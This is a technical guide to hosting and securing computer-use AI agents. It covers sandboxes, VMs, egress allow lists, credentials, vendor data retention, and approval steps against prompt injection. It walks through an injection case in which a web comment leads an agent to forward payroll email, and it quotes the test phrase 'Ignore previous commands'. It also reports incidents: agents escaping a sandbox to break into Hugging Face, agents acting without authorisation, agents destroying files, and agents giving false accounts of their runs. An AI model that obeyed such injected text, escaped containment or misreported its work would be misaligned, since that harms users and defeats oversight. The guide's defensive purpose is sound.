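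With eight OSWorld desktops running at once, average memory per desktop fell from 2,654 to 837 MiB. Preparation time fell from 20.75 to 5.84 seconds, and the system completed 3.1 times as many attempts in the same time. In a separate measurement in the paper, desktop memory fell by a factor of only 1.45, so the benefit seems to depend on how the desktops are used.

The paper's headline figures are larger: 6.2 times the throughput, 9.2 times less memory and 504 times less additional storage. All three come from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. However, the exact measurements in the paper's table work out to improvements of about 4.3, 1.7 and 390 times. The OSWorld results for eight desktops are the same in both places, so they are the better guide. They are also the ones that matter for desktop work.

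Yan and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, and all 12 average scores were higher with shared programs than with Docker. One model rose from 24.4% to 34.4% on OSWorld. Sharing programs should not make a model better at using them. But the researchers count unresolved faults in the environment as failed tasks, so the scores may be higher because their system broke down less often than Docker did. If so, the host, not the agent, caused some of the failures in the Docker results. The ten-point difference on OSWorld is also twice the largest gap that Zhou and colleagues found, which is another reason not to compare scores from different set-ups too closely.

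Isolation here depends on identifying every piece of data that an attempt can change. If the developer overlooks a cache, one attempt could affect another. Resets can also go wrong, because an old request may arrive after the new capsule is in place. Yan and colleagues ran 100 stress tests in which their system finished or rejected old requests before switching, and it never mixed old and new data. A simpler version that switched immediately mixed them in all 100. This is encouraging for training on invented data, but separate desktops remain safer for two customers' payrolls, since a single mistake in the sharing rules could expose one customer's data to the other's agent.

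### Copying a desktop in the middle of a task

Some tasks would be easier if the agent could try an action and then undo it. It might need to run an unfamiliar macro on a spreadsheet without knowing whether the macro will overwrite the wrong column. Copying the file first would protect it, but would not preserve open windows, unsaved changes or browser tabs.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that copies a whole running desktop. The system briefly pauses the original container, records its running programs and recreates them in a new container. The two containers share memory at first, and the system makes a private copy of a page only when one of them changes it. It treats files similarly. It saves everything to disk in the background, so the agent does not have to wait.

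The software that draws the windows also has to be inside the container, or the copied programs would depend on a display outside the copy. Each copy then has its own pointer and clipboard, so a person can keep working in the original while the agent tries the macro in the copy. The harness keeps the copy if the macro works and discards it otherwise.

Huang and colleagues compared their system with copying a KVM virtual machine and with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running programs to disk and restores them. Their system made copies up to 4.9 times faster than KVM and 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks finished up to 1.9 times faster than with KVM and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU, a smaller gain because the system does not shorten the model's response time. Making 16 copies took about 10 seconds with their system and more than 50 with CRIU. All the tests ran on an ordinary desktop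 PC with 32 GB of memory.

These gains apply to agents that copy their desktop often, for example to try several approaches and keep the best. An agent that works straight through a task would benefit little. The system also needs a modified Linux kernel, so it cannot run where the user cannot replace the kernel.

A copy of a desktop does not include the outside services the desktop was connected to. The system closes those connections when it makes the copy, and each copy has to reconnect. Discarding a copy also does not undo an email or a payment the agent has already sent. If the agent runs a macro on a local file, the harness can discard the result, but if the agent submits the figures to a web-based accounting system, they stay there whichever copy the harness keeps.

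### Connecting to a rented desktop

A rental company's commands for clicking and typing seldom match the model's actions exactly, so the developer needs an adapter to translate between them. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives a complete example, in which an agent fills in a long conference registration form on a Linux desktop from Daytona.

Most of the adapter is simple. It passes on click coordinates, changes key names such as "ArrowDown" to Daytona's "down", and converts scrolling distances from pixels to mouse-wheel notches, at 100 pixels per notch. A developer who changes provider has to rewrite only the adapter and the code that creates the desktop, because the rest of the harness does not depend on Daytona.

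The example's adapter does not support middle clicks or horizontal scrolling. When the model outputs either action, the adapter logs a warning and continues as if the action had succeeded. The registration form needs neither, but in a wide spreadsheet the agent could get stuck repeating the same scroll, as with Google's sample code.

The model can describe a drag as a path through several points, but the adapter sends Daytona a separate drag for each section of the path. If each of these drags ends by releasing the mouse button, an agent dragging a file around an obstacle would drop it at the first turn. It's worth testing a drag with a bend before relying on one.

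E2B's desktops come with a VNC stream for people who want to watch. OpenAI connects to Browserbase's browsers through a browser driver called Stagehand.

### Ending a session and starting clean

A rented desktop keeps costing money until its session ends, and an agent that fails partway through a task is the most likely to leave one open. A code example from Steel, another company that rents out browsers, deals with this by setting a 15-minute time limit when it creates the session and releasing the session in a "finally" block, which runs even after an error.

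Both measures are useful because they cover different failures. The "finally" block ends the session promptly after an ordinary error, but it may never run if the developer's computer loses power. The time limit still ends the session in that case, but it must be long enough for the job. If each step takes 15 seconds, a 15-minute session allows 60 steps, and a longer task would lose its desktop partway through.

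The Daytona example cleans up less reliably. It stops the session recording and downloads the video in a "finally" block, but it deletes the desktop in the notebook's last cell. If the agent fails with an error, the developer has to remember to run that cell. Daytona will eventually remove the desktop anyway, but the customer may pay for idle time until then. A better version would save the video and any finished files, then delete the desktop in the same "finally" block.

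Starting each run from a clean desktop matters for accuracy as well as cost. In OpenAI's local demonstration, the agent has to type and save a short note, and the program then reads the file to check it. The program won't start if the note already exists, because an agent that did nothing would then pass the check. An agent could also pass without doing anything if a spreadsheet still contained the figures from yesterday's successful run.

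The easiest way to reset is to delete the desktop and create another from the same image. In the Daytona example, the developer names an exact version of the image, so each new desktop starts with the same software. On the developer's own machine, Docker can delete a container's files as soon as the container stops. Screenshots that the harness saved outside the container remain, as do changes to any host folder attached to the container.

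Starting a new desktop does not undo changes the agent made in online accounts. If an agent enters 20 of 40 rows in a web-based accounting system and then fails, those 20 rows will still be there on the next run. The harness should check which rows exist before retrying, or the agent may enter the first 20 twice.

### Tool versions in other companies' clouds

Companies that already buy computing from Amazon or Microsoft often prefer to get their models from the same provider. The computer-use tool on these clouds can lag behind the model, because the request format includes the tool version, which the cloud company has to support separately. In October 2026, Anthropic listed the following arrangements for Claude.

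| Where the developer gets Claude | Tool versions available | What the Claude 5.5 models accept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or Google Cloud | The August 2026 toolset, and earlier versions for older models | Only the August 2026 toolset |
| Amazon Bedrock | Earlier beta versions | The November 2025 version |
| Microsoft Foundry | Earlier beta versions | No version listed |

Claude Opus 5.5 needs one format on Anthropic's service and another on Bedrock. A company that wants to switch between the two when one is unavailable has to write and test both.

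With the November 2025 version, the developer must include a beta label in every request and state the screen size. The August toolset returns an error if the developer states the screen size. Zooming is off by default in the November version and on by default in the August one, so an agent that reads small spreadsheet text well on Anthropic's service may do worse on Bedrock until the developer turns zooming on.

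The one advantage of the earlier versions is that they take up less of each request. Declaring the August toolset adds about 4,500 tokens, compared with roughly 1,200 for the older tools. Over 50 steps, that adds up to about 225,000 tokens, compared with 60,000. Caching reduces the difference in cost.

Microsoft's service for OpenAI models was also restrictive at first. In December 2025, it offered only one computer-use model, in three regions, to customers whose applications Microsoft had approved (*Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*). That model requested one action at a time, whereas OpenAI's current tool can request several at once. Code written for the older model needs changes to the loop that carries out the actions, as well as a new model name.

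### Windows and macOS

The containers described above run Linux desktops, so an agent that has to use the Windows version of Excel needs a Windows computer or a Windows VM. Zhou and colleagues' project still uses a VM for its Windows tasks, so the savings they measured for containers do not apply to those tasks. A self-managed Windows VM needs hardware virtualisation, a Windows licence and enough memory for a complete second operating system.

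A Windows PC or a Mac can still host a Linux container. Docker runs a small Linux VM in the background and places the containers inside it. The containers share the VM's memory, so a laptop with 32 GB may have much less available for agents. The agent also gets a Linux desktop and cannot access the Windows or Mac programs installed on the laptop.

Operating real Mac programs requires macOS, which Apple licenses only for its own hardware. A developer can use a spare Mac, a macOS VM on a Mac or a rented machine. On a Mac, the driver won't work properly with any model until someone gives it permission in the system settings to record the screen and control the computer.

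Renting desktops is becoming easier. In May 2026 Daytona offered computer use on Linux but limited Windows and macOS to customers in a private trial. By June its documentation listed Windows alongside Linux and covered macOS desktops separately. For a company with no Windows servers or spare Macs, renting may be the quickest way to find out whether an agent can use a particular program.

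## Limiting what the agent's machine can reach

An agent with its own container, VM or rented desktop can still do damage, and how much depends on what that environment can reach, such as the user's files, signed-in accounts and other machines on the network. Each of these needs its own boundary, and even a very strong VM does not protect a password saved inside it.

### What can go wrong

Accidents are probably the most common problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 130 of them the model took a wrong action, while 21 involved prompt injection, in which the model treats text or images in its environment as the user's instructions. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In 40% of the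 cases where the researchers could tell whether the data was recoverable, some or all of it was permanently lost.

Public reports can't show how often runs go wrong, because few people write about runs that go well. Coding agents rely more on a command line than on a mouse, but Claude typically has a command line alongside the computer tool, so the same accidents can happen on a desktop.

Limiting which files the agent can change helps contain accidents. In the spreadsheet job, the guest (the container or VM in which the agent works) needs only a copy of one spreadsheet. If the agent ruins the copy, the original and everything else on the host are unharmed. An overlay file system goes further by recording the agent's changes in a separate layer, which a person can inspect and then apply or discard. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds changes back in a similar way and tested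 it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and the user could still reject it in the other three.

A malicious download may try to break out of the guest and take over the host. The boundary between guest and host has to stop it, and containers and VMs differ considerably in how well they do this. Deleting the guest afterwards removes the program, unless someone has already copied the infected file out and opened it on their own computer.

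Restoring a backup does not undo a leak, so logins need different protection. If the agent's browser is signed in to an accounting system, a malicious program in the same guest may be able to copy the login and send it elsewhere. The best defence is to keep the credential out of the guest. If the job makes that impossible, the operator (whoever runs the environment) can restrict what the account may do and where the guest can send data. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied.

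An agent can also attack other machines without leaving its guest VM. Even a VM that is perfectly isolated from its host may still be able to contact the file server on an office network. An egress allow list prevents this by blocking all connections from the sandbox except those to listed destinations.

### What sharing a kernel means

A program must ask the kernel to open a file or send network traffic, through a request known as a system call. On a server with ten containers, the programs in all ten send their system calls to the same kernel, which also runs the host and keeps the containers apart. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel can therefore escape to the host and from there reach the other nine containers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on shared servers, treats an ordinary container as too weak for agents that run generated code,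 because one such flaw is enough to let that code escape.

| Boundary | Kernel that the agent's programs use | What an attack on the host must get through | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host's kernel | Strength depends heavily on the settings |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute, then the host's kernel | Slow when programs open many files |
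| MicroVM | Its own, usually a minimal Linux kernel | The program that runs the VM, with few simulated devices | Needs hardware virtualisation |
| Full VM | Its own, for Linux, Windows or another system | The program that runs the VM, with more simulated devices | Uses more memory and starts more slowly |
| Separate physical machine | Its own, on its own hardware | The network, or anything a person copies across | A second computer to buy, maintain and reset |

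gVisor handles most system calls itself, so a malicious program would have to find a flaw in gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, pure calculation runs at about normal speed under gVisor, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Starting a browser or an office suite opens many files, so it makes sense to time those programs before choosing gVisor for a desktop. Network delays matter much less. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the added delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds per connection, while a model's reply takes 500 to 3,000.

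A microVM is a VM with most of its simulated hardware removed, so it starts quickly and has fewer places for flaws. Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The desktop inside the VM needs its usual memory and startup time on top of this. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox that uses Firecracker and reports that E2B also builds its sandboxes on it.

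Anthropic gives slightly inconsistent guidance on whether a VM is better than gVisor. Its *Choose a sandbox environment* calls a dedicated VM the strongest separation, but its deployment guide rates both "excellent" if set up correctly and warns that a VM is only as secure as the software that runs it and simulates its devices. A VM still seems the better default for desktops because it doesn't share the host's kernel and can run Windows. gVisor is a reasonable choice on a cloud server that doesn't support hardware virtualisation.

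A separate physical machine removes the shared kernel and hardware, but not the shared network. If a spare Mac is signed in to the owner's email and connected to the company's file server, an agent running on it can reach both, so the separate hardware provides little isolation in practice.

A carefully configured container is probably enough for an agent that works on one trusted website with one trusted program. An agent should have its own VM if it opens unfamiliar pages or email attachments, or if it shares a server with agents working for other customers.

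### What the vendor secures and what the operator must do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance for customers who supply the sandbox for a hosted agent. In its *Security model*, Anthropic takes responsibility for the parts it runs, including keeping customers separate from each other and protecting the integrity of sessions and the work queue. It does not inspect the customer's image and can't detect malicious software planted there. It also can't separate tools from each other inside the sandbox or know that a customer's key has leaked.

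The operator therefore has to secure the guest. Anthropic recommends three settings that limit what a malicious program can do before it ever attacks the kernel:

- The agent's programs should run under an ordinary user account instead of root, the Linux administrator account. Otherwise, a program that escapes from a container may have administrator powers on the host.
- The operator should drop any Linux capabilities that the programs don't need. These are the separate powers into which Linux divides those of root, such as changing network settings.
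- The root file system, which contains the operating system and its programs, should be read-only, so that nothing can replace the browser with an altered copy.

Browsers and office programs save settings in the user's home directory, so a desktop needs a writable area there even when the rest of the disk is read-only. Anthropic's sample configuration provides one in memory, and its contents are lost when the container stops. The sample also limits the container to 2 GB of memory and 100 processes, so that a faulty program can't use up the host's resources. Those limits suit a coding agent, but Yan and colleagues measured about 2.6 GB for a working desktop, and a browser with many tabs may need more than 100 processes.

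The operator is also responsible for setting network rules, deciding how long to keep logs, choosing which folders to share, and protecting the key the sandbox uses to collect work from Anthropic. Anyone who steals the key could collect jobs from that environment's queue and send back false results. Anthropic advises storing it in a secrets manager, a service built to hold passwords and keys, and replacing it immediately if it may have leaked.

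OpenAI divides responsibility in much the same way but is more specific about keys. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* places the main API key, which can start sessions and run up charges, in the customer's application, and a restricted key that can only connect environments in the sandbox. Code written by the agent can read the restricted key, so OpenAI tells customers to remove every other permission from it. The sandbox opens all its connections itself, to two OpenAI hosts, so the customer's firewall doesn't have to admit incoming traffic.

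OpenAI also advises separate environments for separate users or workloads, because agents in the same environment can access the same files and credentials. Under this advice, two departments of the same company would run their payroll jobs in separate sandboxes.

These documents describe harnesses hosted by the vendors. A developer who operates a desktop through Anthropic's computer tool also runs the harness, and so is responsible for securing the main API key as well as for every duty above.

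### A sound configuration, in order

The first step is to set up a disposable guest containing the spreadsheet program, a browser and a copy of the file. OpenAI's local recipe attaches no host folders, credentials or Docker socket. Programs send commands to Docker through this socket, so an agent with access to it could start a new container with the host's whole disk attached, bypassing the original container's isolation.

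In OpenAI's recipe, the harness and the API key stay on the host. The guest never receives the key, because only the harness contacts the model. Anthropic's sample runs the agent loop in the same container as the desktop, which is convenient for a demonstration but puts the key where the agent runs commands. Keys can also leak through environment variables, the settings that a program passes to other programs it starts. OpenAI advises starting a local browser with an empty set of these variables.

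Some programs in the guest may need their own credentials. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, can add them from outside the guest. In *Tracekit Box*, the guest holds only a placeholder. The host's proxy replaces it with the real credential in requests to approved destinations and removes the credential from replies. To do this on encrypted connections, the proxy has to decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, so the operator must install the proxy's certificate in the guest.

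OpenAI binds the sample viewer's port to 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The viewer has no password, so if the operator opened the port to the office network, anyone on that network could take over the agent's mouse and keyboard. A service that lets people watch remotely needs a login for each session.

The egress allow list determines which sites the guest can contact. In OpenAI's recipe, the guest is on an internal network with no route to the internet, and only the viewer connects to both that network and a second one. For a job that needs the web, the operator can add a proxy that also connects to both networks and forwards requests only to approved domains. The spreadsheet job might need only the site with the source figures. The guest doesn't need access to the model's vendor, because the harness contacts the vendor from the host. The list may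 grow a little, since many websites load their login pages or images from other domains.

According to Anthropic, some programs ignore the usual proxy settings and connect directly, so setting a proxy inside the guest is not enough. The network itself must block every other route. An allow list can't stop the agent from sending data to an approved site. If the list includes a file-sharing service, a malicious program could upload the spreadsheet there. A basic proxy checks only the host name that the program supplies, so software in the guest can sometimes disguise a connection to a blocked host. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but it requires the extra certificate work.

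Two incidents in July 2026 show why these limits belong outside the model. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test with deliberately open internet access, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Telling an agent which sites to visit is therefore no substitute for blocking the rest. The OpenAI case is also a reason to keep the proxy and firewall up to date, because the agents got past technical controls.

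If the job requires signing in, the agent should have its own account for that task. Anthropic advises against giving the model login details at all, but many office jobs require them. For a web-based accounting system, a sensible compromise is an account that can enter draft rows but can't approve payments or export the payroll. A person can type the password through the viewer, which keeps it out of the conversation with the model. The browser still stores a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user signed in, and a thief could use it without the password. Signing out and closing other active sessions at the end of the run limits that risk.

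After the run, the operator copies out the finished spreadsheet and deletes the guest. This removes cookies, altered browser settings and anything malicious that the agent downloaded, so the next run starts clean. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session because a sandbox that several users share can carry contamination from one user to the next.

Logs should be stored outside the guest. Otherwise a malicious program could alter them, and the reset will delete them. The harness can record each action and screenshot on the host, while the proxy records which sites the guest contacted. The agent's own account of a run is a poor substitute for these logs. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. Screenshots may show salaries or customer details,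 so the operator needs rules for who can open them and when to delete them.

These limits are worth testing before connecting a model. From inside the guest, a developer can try to open a blocked website, contact another office computer and find a file that exists only on the host. All three attempts should fail, as should an attempt to open the viewer from a different machine.

### What still leaves the machine

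The model's vendor still receives the screenshots, however strict the sandbox is. Using a dedicated guest keeps emails and chat messages open on someone's own desktop out of those screenshots, and the operator can hide columns that the job doesn't need.

Neither vendor trains its models on business customers' data by default, but both may keep the data for a time. Anthropic's documents differ somewhat on its default retention. According to *API and data retention*, the company does not retain prompts and outputs except for certain models, while *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?* says it deletes screenshots within 30 days. Without a written agreement, it is safer to plan for 30 days. A company that runs 20 jobs a day, with 50 screenshots each, could then have 30,000 screenshots stored with the vendor at any time.

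Customers can ask Anthropic for zero data retention, and the computer tool is eligible. But Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models, unless it expressly authorises an exception or the customer qualifies for a newer arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 also supports computer use and has no such requirement. Under any arrangement, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

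OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API, through which developers use the computer tool, also stores each response for at least 30 days by default. Developers can turn off this storage in a request, but that doesn't affect the monitoring log. To keep their content out of both, customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention. Even then, OpenAI scans every submitted image for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for manual review. Agents API sessions remain until the customer deletes them.

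A European company can have its requests processed and stored in Europe if it runs the harness itself and uses the Responses API. Hosting only the sandbox isn't enough, because the Agents API doesn't offer European processing and storage. OpenAI requires extra approval for image input in Europe, including screenshots, so the company should get that approval before it builds anything. Regional processing costs 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

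Buying Claude through a cloud company can also change who processes the data. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes it under its own retention rules. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic remains the processor. Google Cloud offers one version in which Google is the processor and another in which Anthropic is. A company whose lawyers have approved only its cloud provider should check who the processor is before it sends any screenshots.

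### What isolation costs the user

Many people who could isolate their agents don't. In an informal survey of 80 people by Prasakis, 68 used AI coding agents, but only 26 of them (38%) currently ran them in a sandbox. Another seven had tried one and stopped. Prasakis recruited mostly through professional and university contacts, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxing is probably less common among ordinary users.

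Most of the complaints were about everyday inconvenience. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. However, nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one.

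Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, to address the complaints. It makes the current folder available automatically, lets users copy and paste between the Mac and the sandbox, and keeps the agent's login details on the Mac. Prasakis then compared it with four similar products by testing whether each had built-in ways to do 23 things.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
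|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, each | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel have equal totals at the top, but they differ in how they control internet access, which matters for security. Docker Sandboxes has an allow list that the user can edit during a run, while SideKernel can only switch the internet on or off, apart from the connection to Claude. Docker's product is clearly the better fit for the spreadsheet job, which needs one website, although SideKernel's clipboard and file sharing may be more pleasant to use.

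The scores also have obvious weaknesses. Prasakis developed one of the products, chose the tests and ran them alone. A product passes a test if it has the feature, however awkward the feature is to use, and all 23 tests count equally. The comparison left out sandboxes built for computer use, where pasting into a coding session matters less, and installing office programs and moving finished documents out matter more. SideKernel runs Linux inside the microVM, so it couldn't operate a Mac spreadsheet program.

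An inconvenient sandbox can also weaken security. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox did not suit the work, sometimes because it blocked legitimate tasks. Harnesses often then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the protection off.

A prepared image avoids much of the set-up work and still allows the reset, provided the operator makes it before any agent has used the machine. SideKernel also lets users save changes from a running sandbox for later sessions, but if the agent has already downloaded something malicious, the user may save that too.

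## Hostile text on the screen and approval of actions

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the agent still needs some access to do its job, and prompt injection exploits that access. If the model treats text on a web page as its user's instructions, it can misuse the accounts and files the operator gave it, without escaping the sandbox.

### From a web page to the mailbox

Suppose the spreadsheet job ends with an email to an accountant, so the guest has a mailbox open beside the spreadsheet. An attacker has posted a comment on the web page that contains the source figures, telling readers to forward the latest payroll message to an address before they use the table. The model receives the comment in the same screenshot as the figures. If the attack works, the model switches to the mailbox, opens the payroll message, clicks Forward, types the attacker's address and clicks Send.

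A VM doesn't stop hostile text on the screen from getting an agent to email an attacker, because no program has attacked the kernel. The egress allow list has to include the mail service, which then delivers the message. The login is genuine, and deleting the VM afterwards doesn't recall the email.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to place content somewhere the agent will read it, and does not need access to the conversation between the user and the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example, in which the user asks the agent to summarise an inbox that contains an email with hidden text. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular.

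An agent that works only from screenshots can be misled only by what appears in them, including small or faint text that a person would overlook. If a script also gives the agent the page's text, the agent can be misled by words that the browser never displays.

### Defences that come with the API

Vendors train their models to resist injected instructions, and their services add further checks. The defaults differ considerably.

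| | Claude | Gemini | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Scans what the computer tools return | Can attach a safety decision to an action, but does not scan screenshots | Can return pending safety checks |
| Response to a suspected problem | Steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user | Asks for confirmation or blocks the action | Leaves the application to handle the check |
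| What the developer can change | Turn the scan off through Anthropic's support | Turn the screenshot scan on, and some action policies off | Add a human approval callback |

Claude's scan prompts the model to check with the user rather than blocking anything itself, so it works only if somebody is there to answer. Anthropic lists unattended runs as one reason to opt out, but opting out removes a safeguard when nobody is watching. A harness for unattended work can instead end the run when Claude asks a question and save the screenshot for a person to review later.

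Google's screenshot scan works with Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models and blocks execution when it detects hidden instructions. Google's sample loop turns the scan on in every request. The scan covers screenshots, so a developer who also gives the model text from the page should check that text separately.

Gemini's safety decisions concern the action itself and cover seven categories, including payments, messages, new accounts, file changes and acceptance of legal terms. A developer whose agent archives old logs can turn off the category for changing data, though Google warns that the service may still prompt for confirmation.

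Part of Google's sample code is risky to copy. The function that should ask the user for confirmation only prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE". The program then reports to Google that the user has acknowledged the risk, although nobody has answered. The main Python loop in the same guide does not read the safety decision. OpenAI's sample is safer by default because it stops when it receives a pending safety check. OpenAI tells developers to add an approval callback only if their application can handle such checks.

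### Other clouds and open-weight models

Anthropic describes the scan as automatic for users of its computer-use tools and does not limit it to its own service. It is unclear from this description whether the scan also runs on clouds that carry only the earlier beta tools, so a developer who buys Claude through Amazon or Microsoft may want to get a written answer from the provider.

Testing for Claude's scan is difficult because if Claude ignores a harmless instruction that the developer puts on a test page, the reason could be either the scan or the model's training. Google's scan is easier to test because it blocks execution. The developer can display a phrase such as "Ignore previous commands" (Google's own example) and see whether the service stops the run. With OpenAI's models on another cloud, the absence of pending checks proves little, because the service may not issue them there.

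An open-weight model running on the user's own hardware lacks the vendor's scans and safety decisions. The remaining protections are the model's training, which may provide little, and whatever the operator adds. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin et al., 2026) tested nine openly available models on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the user's request is harmless but the situation makes carrying it out dangerous. The best model avoided the harmful outcome in only 14% of cases, and six of the nine did so in 5% or less.

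An operator can add a separate classifier to check each screenshot before the main model receives it. Kang and colleagues also describe defences that need no retraining, such as ProjGuard, which monitors a run and calls a corrective module when it detects a possible risk. These tools can help, but an operator who chooses an open-weight model for privacy should expect to do more of this work than a customer of a vendor's API.

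### An approval step in the driver

The operator's own approval rules belong in the driver, because every click and keystroke passes through it. Under OpenAI's guidance, a model's request to act does not count as the user's permission. An approval step has four parts, which the email to the accountant illustrates.

**The driver can check each action against a rule.** In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge. The driver lets it type only "Mira", only in the name field, and click only the button that creates the badge. The rule covers the content of an action as well as its type. For the spreadsheet job, the driver could allow edits to the sheet but require approval for emails to anyone except the accountant.

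Such rules are harder to write when the model controls the computer through screenshots. If the model asks to click at (640, 300), the driver can't tell from the coordinates alone that the Send button is there. In a browser, the driver can look up the page element at that position. On a desktop, it may have to use the operating system's accessibility interface, which describes on-screen controls for screen readers. It is often simpler to close the mailbox and give the model a separate function for sending mail. The function receives the recipient as text, so one line of code can check the address.

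**A person should approve the action where the rule requires it.** The request should show the recipient, subject and attachment, which the driver should read from the application. The model's own explanation, such as Gemini's "intent" field, is useful in a log but is a poor substitute for these details, because a model that has followed an injected instruction may describe the forwarded payroll message as a routine part of the job.

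**The driver should check the screen again just before acting.** A person may take a minute to answer an approval request, and the screen can change in that time. If a new email arrives and pushes the others down by one row, an approved click on one message lands on another. For this reason, OpenAI's sample driver rechecks the control's position immediately before clicking. For an email, the driver should also compare the recipient, text and attachment with what the person approved, since the Send button can stay in the same place while the recipient changes. If anything differs, the driver should ask again.

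**The driver can verify the result** after the click by looking in the Sent folder for one message, to the accountant, with the right file attached. OpenAI's booking demonstration similarly checks the saved fields and the confirmation after it submits a reservation. This last check can't undo a mistake, but it can stop the agent from sending the same email twice or reporting success when nothing was sent.

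### Batches and scripts

A model may return several actions together, such as clicking Forward, typing the attacker's address and clicking Send. If the driver applies its approval rule only to the first action, it will approve a harmless click and then send the message. Anthropic therefore tells developers who use human confirmation to check before each action in a batch. OpenAI's rule is to stop before the first action that needs consent, which lets the agent finish the safe steps before it.

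If the person declines, the harness has to report to the model which actions ran and which did not. It should also discard the draft addressed to the attacker, because it is still open on the screen and a later click could send it.

Scripts are harder to control because a single call can contain a hundred actions. OpenAI's demonstration displays each generated script and runs it only if someone types "yes". OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration, which does not replace permission checks in the runtime and helper functions.

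A mail function that asks for approval provides little protection if the same script can click the Send button itself. OpenAI also warns that neither restricting Python's global variables nor using Node.js's vm module, which runs JavaScript in a separate context, creates a security boundary. The approval check should therefore run outside the process that executes the model's code. For a job that can send messages or move money, structured actions are easier to supervise than scripts, though they take longer.

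### How often to ask

If a company runs 20 jobs a day with 50 actions each, approving every action means 1,000 decisions, which take almost three hours at ten seconds each. Approving only the final email in each job takes just over three minutes. Asking for fewer approvals is also likely to be safer, because people who approve hundreds of harmless clicks will probably stop reading the requests.

OpenAI suggests three levels of control:

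- The user must take over to complete a password change or get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent must always ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, makes a payment, installs newly downloaded software or changes who has access to an account.
- Permission in the original request is enough for actions such as signing in to a named site, uploading a file or renaming one.

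OpenAI advises having the agent do the safe work first and ask for approval when it reaches a risky step. The agent may combine several well-defined actions in one request, but should not ask for approval of steps that are still unclear.

Google's sample instructions are stricter in some ways. They require confirmation for signing in to any account, saving files from the web and transferring a user's data between systems. Applied literally, they could interrupt the spreadsheet job several times before it reached the email. They are looser about forms, which the agent may fill in before asking permission to submit them. OpenAI treats typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, so the agent has to ask before typing. OpenAI's rule is safer for web forms because some pages send or save text before anyone presses a button.

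Asking a person for approval also assumes that they can recognise an attack. VentureBeat reported that Willison thought it unfair to expect ordinary users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". A request that shows an unfamiliar recipient is much easier to judge than a general warning to stay alert, which is another reason to put specific facts in the approval dialog.

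An agent that runs unattended needs a different design, because automatic approval defeats the purpose of the check. For the spreadsheet job, the agent can save every email as a draft, and a person can send them all at the end of the day. The agent's mailbox account should not have permission to send, because a misled model could send emails even when instructed to save them as drafts.

Software can also approve some actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now has an automatic mode by default, which scans incoming content for injected instructions and uses a second classifier to block potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. Developers using a different harness would have to build the action classifier themselves, and it could still approve a dangerous email that looked normal.

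### Measured attack success

The most detailed recent figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition behind them, in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models in tool-use, coding and computer-use settings. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met conditions for concealing it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models from 0.5% to 8.5%.

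Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks on less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones. An attacker can therefore develop a prompt against a resistant model and reuse it on others. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability, so a high score on desktop tasks is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks.

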